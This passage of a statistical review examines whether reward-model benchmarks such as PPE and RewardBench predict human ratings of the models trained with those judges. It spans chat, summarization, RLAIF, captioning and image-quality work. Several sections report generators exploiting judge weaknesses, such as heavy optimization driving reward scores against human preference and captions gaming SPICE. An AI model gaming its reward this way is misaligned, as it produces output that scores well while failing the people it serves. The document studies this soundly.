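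The other half has answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Four models each answered questions from five existing tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Each model answered every question 32 times, and the researchers mostly dropped questions that it almost always got right or almost always got wrong. That left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers. All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a judge has to tell that model's good answers from its bad ones, as it must during training, and can't do well merely by recognising a stronger model's style.

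PPE includes 12 measures across the two halves. Some are accuracies on individual pairs, and others combine many verdicts. One of these is the Spearman correlation between the ranking of the 20 models implied by a judge's verdicts on the human-vote pairs and the ranking implied by people's votes.

### Training the generators and collecting votes

The nine reward models were popular, recent and high-scoring on RewardBench. Frick and colleagues expected such models to be the hardest to tell apart. They didn't test more because of the cost.

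Every generator started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts included 7,000 from the same pool of Chatbot Arena votes, 500 from the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 500 from the mathematics test MATH. The starting model wrote its 16 answers to each prompt with varying amounts of randomness to make them more diverse, and each judge scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer that a judge scored highest became the chosen response, and the one at the randomly drawn rank became the rejected response.

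The researchers trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings for every judge and a β of 0.1. With DPO, a wider spread of scores could not give a judge an advantage.

An estimated 6,120 people cast the 12,190 votes over six days, from 10 to 16 September, in the site's usual blind format. The median visitor voted once, so a few frequent voters could not have dominated the result. The vote included three unaltered models alongside the nine generators: the starting model, its 70-billion-parameter counterpart, and the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

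That makes 12 models, although the paper gives the number as 13. The paper's average of 2,032 votes per model is also correct only for 12 models, because each of the 12,190 votes involves two. The 13 is probably a mistake, and it doesn't affect the scores.

### What the voters preferred

The table lists each generator by the judge that trained it. The win rates come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the Arena Scores. The last two columns are static measures from PPE.

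| Judge | Arena Score (95% interval) | Expected win rate against the starting model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with the human ranking of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 55.4% | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 54.4% | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 53.7% | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 53.2% | 59.1% | 0.69 |
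| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 51.6% | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| *None (starting model)* | 1178 (1168–1187) | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 49.7% | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49.3% | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 49.1% | 59.3% | 0.86 |

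The best and worst generators are 44 points apart, so the best should beat the worst in about 56% of votes. That difference is modest for any single answer but large compared with the gains from other ways of improving a model. The unaltered 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 1228, 50 points above the small starting model, while training the small model with the best judge raised its score by 38 points.

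The intervals extend about 9 points to each side of a score. If the errors in two scores are independent, the scores need to differ by about 13 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the voting. By that standard, four judges clearly improved the starting model: the two Athene models, InternLM2-7B and OffsetBias. ArmoRM's gain of 11 points falls just short. The other four produced no detectable gain, and their generators all scored slightly below the starting model. The recipe alone can't explain these failures, since it worked with other judges.

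Every generator in the top four scores at least 24 points higher than every generator in the bottom four. The order within each group is much less certain. The two Athene generators are seven points apart, and the bottom four are within four points of each other.

The published intervals may be too narrow, but this division would remain with wider ones. If every vote had picked a winner, about 2,000 votes per model would have given intervals of roughly ±14 points. The narrower published intervals would make sense if about half the votes were ties, which is plausible for models this similar. With the wider intervals, a difference would need to be about 20 points to be statistically significant, and the gap between the two groups would still be large enough.

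The precision comes from combining votes across opponents. Each pair of models met only about 190 times on average. Even without ties, a test on that many votes would distinguish a true win rate of 56% from 50% only about 40% of the time.

A judge's size did not reliably predict how well its generator scored. The largest judge, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-scoring generator. The generator trained with InternLM2-7B scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 54%. On the static measures, the smaller InternLM2 judge was about one percentage point more accurate on human votes, but it picked the correct answer in only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing, compared with 58% for the larger one.

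### How much of the preference was for style

Frick and colleagues also used a regression to adjust the scores for answer length and markdown formatting. The top five generators kept their order, but the best generator's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32, and the range from best to worst shrank from 44 points to 39. Voters' tastes in length and formatting therefore account for only a small part of the gains, as far as the regression can separate them from content.

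PPE includes a simple baseline that favours the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, more than Nemotron, OffsetBias or Skywork's Gemma model did. The researchers didn't train a generator with this baseline. That would have been a useful comparison, because it would have shown how many of the nine judges produced a better generator than a preference for length alone.

### Which static measures predicted the ranking

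Frick and colleagues correlated their static measures with the generators' Arena Scores and reached four main conclusions.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, ahead of the measures based on correct answers. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall but doesn't specify which measure it belongs to.

A judge's ability to rank whole models barely predicted how people rated the models trained with it. Skywork's Gemma model, for example, was the least accurate of the nine judges on individual pairs, yet its ranking of the 20 models was the closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.95. Mistakes on single pairs can cancel out when a judge ranks models over thousands of pairs, provided that they don't favour particular models. In training, however, the judge chooses among 16 answers from one model, and each wrong choice puts a worse answer into the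 training data. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post about PPE, accordingly suggests that accuracy may be suitable for selecting judges for training, and ranking correlation for selecting judges to evaluate models.

Another reason may be that a judge can rank 20 models using features that distinguish strong models from weak ones, but these features help little when all the answers come from one model. This would fit with the Gemma judge also having the lowest average accuracy of the nine on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from a single model.

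A judge's scores on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted its generator's performance better than its average score did. The researchers put scores for six categories, including hard prompts, easy prompts, coding and mathematics, on a common scale and summarised each judge by its lower scores instead of its mean. This raised the correlation for accuracy to as much as 0.80. The researchers suggest that a generator can exploit any domain in which its judge is weak. Skywork's Llama model fits this explanation, because it was the third most accurate of the nine on easy prompts but only sixth on mathematics, and its generator came sixth. InternLM2-7B doesn't fit as well, because it had the lowest accuracy of the nine on PPE's coding test but still trained the third-best generator.

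RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the voters' ranking. All nine judges had high scores, and restricting a comparison to a narrow range weakens any correlation. Chance can then easily make a weak positive correlation negative, so the result doesn't show that a high RewardBench score makes a judge worse. RewardBench might still separate good judges from terrible ones, as RewardBench 2 did in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, but it didn't help to choose among these nine.

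### What nine judges can establish

A correlation across nine judges is a rough estimate. The usual way to put an interval around it is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

95% interval = tanh( atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(number of judges − 3) )

For r = 0.77 and nine judges, atanh(r) is 1.02 and the margin is 0.80, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from 0.22 to 0.95. At 0.22, accuracy would explain about 5% of the variation between generators, while at 0.95 a developer could rank the judges almost correctly from their accuracy, without training any generators. The same correlation would have an interval from 0.50 to 0.90 with 20 judges and from 0.63 to 0.86 with 50.

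Even the nine-judge interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the judges are independent. Six of the nine share a developer with another judge: two Athene, two InternLM2 and two Skywork models.

The scores published with the benchmark are detailed enough to recalculate several of the correlations.

| Static measure | Correlation with Arena Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes, coding prompts | 0.79 | 0.27 to 0.95 |
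| Accuracy on correct and incorrect MATH answers | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 |
| Accuracy on human votes, all prompts | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Average accuracy on the five tests with checkable answers | 0.66 | 0.00 to 0.92 |
| Accuracy on human votes, mathematics prompts | 0.57 | −0.16 to 0.89 |
| Correlation with the human ranking of 20 models | −0.05 | −0.69 to 0.63 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the first five rows means very little. Accuracy on MATH alone did slightly better than accuracy on all the votes, so the results do not establish that human votes make a better test set than answers with checkable solutions. The results also do not firmly establish the contrast between judging pairs and ranking models, because a test that allows for both measures sharing the same nine generators gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between 0.71 and −0.05.

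Choosing the best measure after seeing the results adds to the uncertainty. The main analysis has 74 correlations, from seven measures in seven categories of human votes and five measures on five tests. If 74 independent measures had no relation to the voters' ranking, the highest of their correlations across nine judges would typically be about 0.75. PPE's measures overlap heavily, so the effect of choosing among them is smaller. With ten independent measures, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.54.

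Still, there was good reason to test accuracy first, because developers already used it to select judges. If the researchers had named overall accuracy as their only measure in advance, a correlation of 0.71 would have had a p-value of about 0.03. The finer claims, such as the advantage of looking at a judge's weakest categories, are more doubtful. The increase in correlation to 0.80 is tiny compared with the width of the intervals, and accuracy on coding prompts alone gives almost the same figure.

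### The influence of two judges

The two Athene models were the most accurate judges on human votes, and they trained the two best generators. The correlation between accuracy and Arena Score is 0.71 across all nine judges and falls to 0.28 across the seven that remain without them.

Another way to see their influence is to pair each of the four most accurate judges with each of the four least accurate, and predict that the more accurate one trained the better generator. The prediction is right for 12 of the 16 pairs, including all eight with an Athene judge. For the other eight, it is right four times, no better than chance. OffsetBias, the second least accurate of the nine judges, trained the fourth-best generator and accounts for three of the four failures.

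It would be unfair to discard the Athene judges as outliers, because a measure that identifies the two best judges is useful. But their results may depend on their training data as well as their accuracy. A judge trained on votes like those on Chatbot Arena would tend to score well on PPE and also train a generator that suits Chatbot Arena's visitors. Blind voting prevents voters from favouring a familiar name, but it can't remove that advantage. Frick and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the Athene release, acknowledge that overlap between judges' training data and the benchmark is a real possibility, though nothing in their results shows that it helped Athene in particular.

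Visitors to the same website supplied the votes for the static test (PPE), most of the training prompts and the final ratings. PPE therefore had a better chance of predicting the result than a test set labelled by different people on different prompts. A company whose users are accountants or schoolchildren can't assume that PPE would predict their preferences equally well.

### One generator per judge

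Frick and colleagues put nine numbered generators on the site, one for each judge, and report no repeated training runs. The intervals in the table therefore do not include variation between training runs.

The nine scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, and vote noise explains little of it. How much chance in training explains depends heavily on how much results vary between runs. If the true win rate between generators from two judges varied by 3 percentage points from one pair of runs to the next, as in the earlier invented example, that would equal about 21 Arena points between two generators, or 15 points for each one. Chance in training would then account for about 70% of the variance among the nine scores. If the win rate varied by only 1 percentage point, the share would be about 8%.

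The smaller figure may be closer to the truth, because DPO on stored pairs involves less randomness than reinforcement learning. All the judges scored the same answers, and the generator wrote no new ones during training. The other results weakly support the smaller figure. The two Athene generators finished 7 points apart and the two Skywork generators 3 points apart, which would be somewhat surprising if the results depended mostly on chance. But these pairs could be close by coincidence, and only repeated runs can settle the question.

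Voters clearly preferred the generator trained with the smaller InternLM2 judge, which has 7 billion parameters, to the one trained with the larger judge. Whether this shows that the smaller judge is better for this kind of training depends on how much results vary from run to run. If that variation is 1 percentage point, the 31-point gap is convincing evidence. If it is 3 percentage points, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and a second pair of runs could easily reverse it.

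### How far the result extends

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one starting model and one training method, and they warn that PPO may place different demands on a judge or be more prone to overoptimization. DPO trained each generator on answers that the starting model had already written, so the judges never had to score the unusual answers that reinforcement learning can produce. Several of PPE's other measures track how well a judge chooses as the number of candidate answers grows. The researchers suggest that these may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization, but the experiment couldn't test this.

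Their claim that improving a judge's PPE score will lead to real gains after training is therefore too strong. The nine judges existed before the benchmark, so no one had designed them to do well on it. Once developers optimise judges for PPE, they may raise the score without improving the generator. The researchers can collect fresh votes at any time, which would help against judges that had memorised the old ones, but would not fix a general mismatch between the benchmark and training.

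Later studies have compared static measures with the results of training, but a brief search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no other experiment in which people rated chat models trained with several different reward models. *R-Align* used automatic tests and found a correlation of only 0.37 between judges' accuracy on one preference dataset and the performance of the generators they trained. The judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to compare with performance. A stricter score, which also takes account of whether a judge's reasoning supports its verdict, had a correlation of 0.95. That result is promising, but the researchers had trained some of the judges with their own method for improving such reasoning.

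*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examines judges meant to adapt to individual users. Its Spearman correlations with downstream rankings were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other benchmarks. A ranking of six judges can produce all of these values. If there were six, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily occur by chance.

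## Human feedback, AI feedback and simple metrics compared by human raters

Frick and colleagues compared nine judges. Other experiments with human raters have been smaller. Several compared only two sources of feedback, often to find out whether a cheap one can replace an expensive one. Some used a single judge and asked people whether the trained generator was better than the model it started from. This test can show that a judge is useful, but it can't rank judges, because the generator might have improved more with a different judge. Papers often report both kinds of comparison together, so it helps to check which generators people compared.

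### Learned judges against word overlap

The early experiments concern summarization. Researchers had good reasons to distrust ROUGE, a simple automatic score they used both to evaluate summarizers and as the reward for training them. ROUGE counts how many of the words and phrases in a human-written reference summary also appear in the generated one.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) explains why ROUGE is better suited to evaluating summarizers than to training them. Averaged over many documents, ROUGE scores rank summarizers reliably. But they barely distinguish a good summary of a single article from a mediocre one, and training depends on that distinction. Five years later, Frick and colleagues found a similar contrast between judges that ranked whole models well and judges that produced good generators when used for training.

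Böhm and colleagues trained a judge on crowdworkers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings of held-out summaries, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L, the ROUGE variant used in training. They then used each score to train the same summarizer, which picks sentences from an article for a fixed second model to rephrase.

For each of 20 articles, three people rated two summaries, one from a summarizer trained on the learned judge and one from a summarizer trained on ROUGE. The summarizer trained on the learned judge averaged 2.20 out of 3, and the one trained on ROUGE averaged 1.75. The first was rated higher on 15 articles and the second on three, with two ties. If the two summarizers were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. The summarizer trained on ROUGE still had the higher ROUGE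 scores, so a developer who compared the two with ROUGE would have picked the one that people liked less.

The training was not perfectly matched, because with the learned judge the researchers also stopped the summarizer once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. They chose this limit because the original system's summaries were already about that long, but a limit can cut off repeated sentences regardless of which judge is used in training. Six of the 20 ROUGE summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-judge summaries, so the limit may explain part of the improvement.

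A second test by Böhm and colleagues is less useful for comparing judges. Five people rated extracts from 30 articles. A summarizer trained with the learned judge averaged 2.52, ahead of two earlier systems at 2.27 and 1.66. The summarizers differed in design as well as reward, so the result can't be credited to the judge alone.

### What people thought as optimization went further

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) repeated the exercise with larger models and far more human labels. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on them, and used PPO to train generators against those reward models. To measure quality, they asked their labellers whether each generated summary was better than the one the post's author had written.

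In the best-known result, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter generator trained with a learned judge to the original writers' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. This was strong evidence that a learned judge is worth using, but the test did not compare different judges.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize generators against the judge before its scores became useless. They trained generators against an earlier version of their final reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people's ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions and then declined. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The most heavily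 optimized generator had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues later saw a similar rise and fall in simulation. In the OpenAI experiment, people gave the ratings, so the decline there can't be an artefact of a gold judge. The same judge could have looked helpful, useless or harmful to these raters, depending on the strength of the penalty.

Another OpenAI experiment compared judges by running best-of-n on summaries from one model, using either ROUGE or one of several reward models to choose the summary. As n grew, the quality of the chosen summaries peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any reward model, and at a substantially lower level. This happened even though ROUGE scores each candidate against a human-written summary, which the reward models don't use. The researchers trained no generator for this comparison, so chance variation in generator training can't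 explain the difference.

The agreement rates may explain this. When labellers compared summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE matched their choices about 57% of the time. When both summaries came from a generator trained on human feedback, ROUGE matched them only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time. The drop in ROUGE's agreement reflects the distribution shift described earlier.

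The reward models learned from the choices of the project's own labellers, who also provided the final ratings. This gave the models an advantage over ROUGE that they might not have had with a different group of raters. Böhm and colleagues avoided this overlap because crowdworkers rated the summaries for training and other people rated the results.

The reward models also had faults. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary but also shortened it, the largest reward model used in training preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained generators wrote longer summaries, and after an adjustment for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter generator's win rate against the authors' summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

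### Labels from people and labels from a model

Once learned judges had beaten ROUGE, human labels were the main expense. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could supply them instead. They credit Bai and colleagues (2022) with the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a method called Constitutional AI. Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and the generator also learned by revising its own answers. The resulting model outperformed one with supervised fine-tuning alone, but Lee and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues did not directly compare human and AI feedback.

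They designed their own experiment to make that comparison. The generator was PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. Both judges were reward models of the same size, trained on the same pairs of answers. One was trained on people's choices between the answers, and the other on the choices of PaLM 2 L, a much larger model prompted to pick the better answer.

The researchers gave the large model each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce any preference for the answer shown first. They then trained one generator with each judge, using the same reinforcement learning method and KL penalty, on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies.

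For the first two tasks, raters saw answers to the same prompt from several generators and ranked them without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Three raters assessed every set of answers. In the table, "baseline" is the supervised model that both generators started from, and the last column adjusts for length with a regression like the one described earlier.

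| Task and measure | Raters' result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
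| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

Both trained generators clearly improved on the baseline. For summaries, adjusting for length removes more than half of their win-rate margin over 50%, because their summaries averaged about 160 characters and the baseline's averaged 132. The adjustment makes little difference for helpful replies.

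The adjusted 47% for the two trained generators head to head is harder to interpret. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, and a change of three points is large for such a small difference in length. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment is imperfect, since it assumes the regression has correctly learned how length affects preference.

Harmlessness is the only task with a clear difference between the judges. The generator trained on AI labels gave harmless replies 12 percentage points more often, a statistically significant gap. But this measure does not include usefulness, so a generator that declined every request could score 100%. The result shows that the AI labels led to safer replies, but it does not show that people would have preferred those replies overall.

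The researchers also tried a fourth source of data, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. After the researchers corrected for length, neither judge meaningfully improved on the baseline, so the two generators were similar on this dataset only because neither kind of feedback worked.

### Does 50% mean that the two are equivalent?

Lee and colleagues describe the two summarizers as "equally preferred", meaning that the win rate does not differ significantly from 50%. This is weaker than showing that any difference is small. The strength of the claim depends on the number of ratings, but the paper gives only a total for all of its human evaluations, about 2,000 sets of answers, each seen by three people.

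A rough calculation is still possible. The paper compares about seven groups of generators, so an even split would give each group some 285 sets of answers, or 855 rankings. To allow for three people ranking the same answers, one can use the paper's measure of their agreement, Kendall's W, which ranged from 0.6 to 0.7. It converts to an average correlation between raters:

average correlation = (number of raters × W − 1) / (number of raters − 1)

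With three raters, the result is between 0.40 and 0.55. If we take these values as the intraclass correlation, the 855 rankings give as much information as 400 to 480 independent votes. The 90% interval around a win rate of 50% is then about 46% to 54%, which would be narrow enough to claim equivalence with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

This interval does not include chance variation in training. If pairs of training runs varied by 3 percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, it would widen to between 44% and 56%, and the result would not support even the claim with a 5-point margin. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs, but two of their results hint at how much win rates can vary. The summarizer trained on AI labels beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% of the time in a later experiment with the same labelling prompt. The paper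 does not explain whether this change reflects a new training run, a new round of ratings or both. The 4-point change is twice as large as the difference between the 71% and 73% that the paper treats as comparable.

Carelessness can't explain the 50% split between the two trained generators, because the raters strongly preferred both to the baseline and so could evidently tell good summaries from worse ones. Forcing them to rank without ties also did little harm, because random choices between two indistinguishable summaries average out to half a win each.

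Checkpoint selection is a greater concern. For each generator, the researchers took four checkpoints that scored highly with its own reward model. To choose among them, they used a prompted language model to compare their answers with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples by hand. The procedure was fair in giving each generator the same number of attempts, but if the language model shared PaLM 2 L's preferences, it would have slightly favoured the generator trained on AI labels.

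Two generators can also split the vote evenly and still make different kinds of errors. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the generator trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, where the other did not. The generator trained on AI labels was less fluent and sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples on accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, but a sample that small could only have revealed a large one. A newspaper might accept clumsy sentences to avoid invented facts, so the two generators would not be interchangeable for it even if they split the vote exactly.

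Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labelling one pair cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person. A developer might well accept a small loss of quality for that saving. The experiment makes a large loss unlikely for these two tasks, but it does not show that there is no loss.

### What static accuracy would have predicted

Lee and colleagues also measured how often each reward model agreed with held-out human preferences, so their experiment is a small test of static accuracy too.

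| Task | Accuracy of judge trained on human labels | Accuracy of judge trained on AI labels | Better generator, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | No clear difference |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | No clear difference |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels |

The judge trained on human labels was more accurate in all three tasks, but the generators trained with it were not clearly better in any of them. Part of its accuracy advantage probably came from the test, because the held-out labels have the same source as its training data. It could have learned habits of those annotators that other raters don't share. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best way to assess a reward model's usefulness is to train a generator with it and ask people to evaluate the result.

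Another experiment changed only the prompt given to the large model when it labelled summaries. Labels from a basic prompt matched human choices 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning. Raters preferred the generator trained on the detailed prompt's labels in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% at equal length.

The reward models trained on these labels ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the basic prompt's labels was 77.9% accurate on held-out human preferences, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels. A developer would have chosen the better prompt by checking the labels but the worse one by checking the reward models, which is the more usual practice. The researchers caution that this compares only two generators, and that chance in training could account for much of a 59% win rate.

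The size of the labelling model affected the generator less than the difference in labelling accuracy would suggest. PaLM 2 L matched human choices between summaries 78.0% of the time, and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. Yet the generator trained on the small model's labels beat the baseline in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with the large model's labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues compared the 78.0% with a human agreement rate of 73–77%, but they tested the model only on pairs where the human annotators had been very confident, which somewhat inflates its score.

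### The same small model used in two ways

One of the cleanest comparisons in the paper used the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, as the source of feedback for two summarizers. For the first, PaLM 2 XS labelled pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. For the second, PaLM 2 XS scored each new summary directly from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. To get a finer score than a whole number, the researchers averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability PaLM 2 XS gave each.

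Raters preferred the summarizer trained on direct scores to the one trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% at equal length. Against the baseline, the first won 74% of the time and the second 68%. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a reward model on another model's choices may lose information, and that a reward model trained on the starting generator's answers becomes outdated as the generator changes.

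The small model's position bias may also matter. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the model picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, usually the second. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but the resulting labels for those pairs carry little information about which summary is better. A model that scores one summary at a time cannot have this bias. If the bias does matter, the form of a judge's feedback would again affect what a generator learns, as it did with the true-or-false verdicts that Zhang and colleagues studied.

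Direct scoring also worked for helpful replies, where the judge and the starting generator were the same model. After training, the generator beat the starting model 66% of the time. This compares the generator only with its earlier self, so it shows that a model can usefully judge its own answers, but not that it judges them as well as a larger model would.

### Rubric-based judges

More recent work often uses rubrics, and Weng and colleagues combine a rubric with two other signals. A language model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gives the whole answer a mark out of ten. Small programs check explicit requirements such as a word limit. With each signal on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

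reward = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

where α falls steadily to zero during training, so that the overall impression counts for less as the answers improve. If a prompt has no requirement that a program can check, the formula leaves out the program score and divides by 1 + α.

Weng and colleagues compared this judge with simpler versions of itself and with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the early leader on RewardBench 2. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter generator with each, keeping the prompts and training budget fixed. The last two columns show the trained generator's average score over three tests and its score on the one made up of writing tasks.

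| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of three tests | Writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 40.3 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 84.1 | 44.2 | 58.7 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 47.2 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 47.8 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 85.1 | 49.9 | 59.3 |

The rubric-only judge was seven points less accurate than the Skywork model on RewardBench 2, yet the generator trained with it averaged three points higher. Whether this counts as another failure of static accuracy depends heavily on the choice of tests. Two of the three tests check whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as using a required phrase, which rubrics are well suited to teaching. On the writing test, which GPT-4.1 graded, all four trained generators scored within 1.4 points of one another, and the Skywork model's generator was slightly ahead of the rubric-only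 one. Human ratings would be most informative on this test, because people may care about differences in writing that its scores miss.

Weng and colleagues collected human ratings only for the starting model and the generator trained with the full judge. Three volunteers without special expertise compared 150 anonymous pairs of answers in random order. By majority vote, the trained generator won 50.7% of the pairs, tied 40.7% and lost 8.7%. Counting ties as half-wins gives a win rate of 71%, with a standard error of under 3 points, so the improvement is clear for this pair of models.

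Four language models judged the same pairs, and their majority verdicts gave the trained generator 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses. Weng and colleagues describe the human raters as more conservative. The human raters did declare more ties, but they also preferred the starting model less often. The two groups nearly agree on the overall size of the improvement. Counting ties as half-wins, the language models' win rate is 75%, slightly higher than the human raters'. Excluding ties, it is 83%, compared with 85% for the human raters.

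The researchers call the exercise a diagnostic check, too small to be a definitive human evaluation. It was large enough for that purpose because the trained generator won by a wide margin. The larger limitation is that nobody rated the generators trained with the other judges. The human votes support training with the full rubric-based judge over not training, but they don't show whether training with the Skywork model would have worked as well. Even if the volunteers had compared the generators trained with these two judges on the same 150 prompts, with one vote per prompt and no ties, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the better generator's true win rate was about 61% or more.

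## The same test in captioning, translation, images and music

Researchers in other fields have run this kind of experiment for years. They train one system several times, each time to raise its score on a different automatic measure, and ask people to rate the results. Some of the measures only count matching words or compute pixel differences, but each one serves as the judge during training.

### Captions that score well and read badly

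Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a model to describe a photograph in one sentence, first by imitating human captions and then by using reinforcement learning to raise its score on a chosen reward. One reward was a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, which compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Another was SPICE, which compares only the objects, attributes and relationships that the captions mention.

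SPICE looked like the best judge because earlier research had found it was the only existing measure that correlated strongly with human ratings. But the model trained on it wrote long, repetitive captions, including one that described a bus on a street with a bus on the street in front of a bus. SPICE scores are almost unaffected by grammar or repetition. This flaw would matter little in a test on ordinary captions, which are seldom this repetitive.

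Liu and colleagues conclude that a measure should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those captions. SPICE meets only the first requirement, but training depends heavily on the second because it searches for whatever scores highest.

The researchers then combined SPICE and CIDEr in equal parts to make SPIDEr. They left out the SPICE-only model and had raters assess captions for 492 photographs from three others: the imitation-only model, one trained on the four wording measures and one trained on SPIDEr. Three people rated each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. Only 38% of the imitation-only model's captions were okay or better, compared with 87% of captions written by people. Both other models did better than the imitation-only model, and the SPIDEr model beat the wording model by 4 percentage points, or about 20 captions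 (p = 0.014). Yet the wording model scored higher than the SPIDEr model on all seven automatic measures that the COCO captioning benchmark reports.

The experiment also shows that a poor training method can make a reasonable measure look bad. With an older reinforcement learning method, training on the four wording measures lowered the model's CIDEr score from 0.947 to 0.924, even though CIDEr was part of the reward. Better settings for the same method raised the score to 0.991, and the researchers' own method reached 1.013.

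### Eleven measures of image quality

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) had a way to rule out that explanation in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They trained 44 neural networks, one on each of 11 measures for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing large ones. Every measure compares a processed image with the undamaged original.

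Before asking people for ratings, the researchers scored all the networks on all 11 measures. If training had worked, the network trained on a measure should beat the other ten on that measure. This was true for 43 of the 44 networks, so a poor human rating probably reflected a problem with the measure rather than the training. This also shows why a measure can't be used to evaluate the network trained on it, since nearly every network would have come first.

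Twenty-five people then compared the networks' outputs in 4,400 pairs, with the original image displayed between the two outputs. At least five people judged each pair. Five extra pairs with an obvious answer showed that everyone was paying attention.

The best measure depended on the task. The networks that removed noise best were trained on mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between corresponding pixels, and on MS-SSIM, a widely used measure of structural similarity. On the other three tasks, people preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS, which compare features that a neural network extracts from the two images.

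The table compares these results with a standard static test on TID2013, a database of 3,000 artificially distorted images with human ratings. The paper gives correlations for every measure except MAE.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings on TID2013 | Typical result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | False ripples around edges |
| FSIM | 0.851 | False ripples around edges |
| DISTS | 0.830 | Among the two best on three tasks |
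| GMSD | 0.823 | False ripples, darkened images |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | Among the two best at removing noise, blurred elsewhere |
| NLPD | 0.808 | Blurring |
| MAD | 0.740 | White dots |
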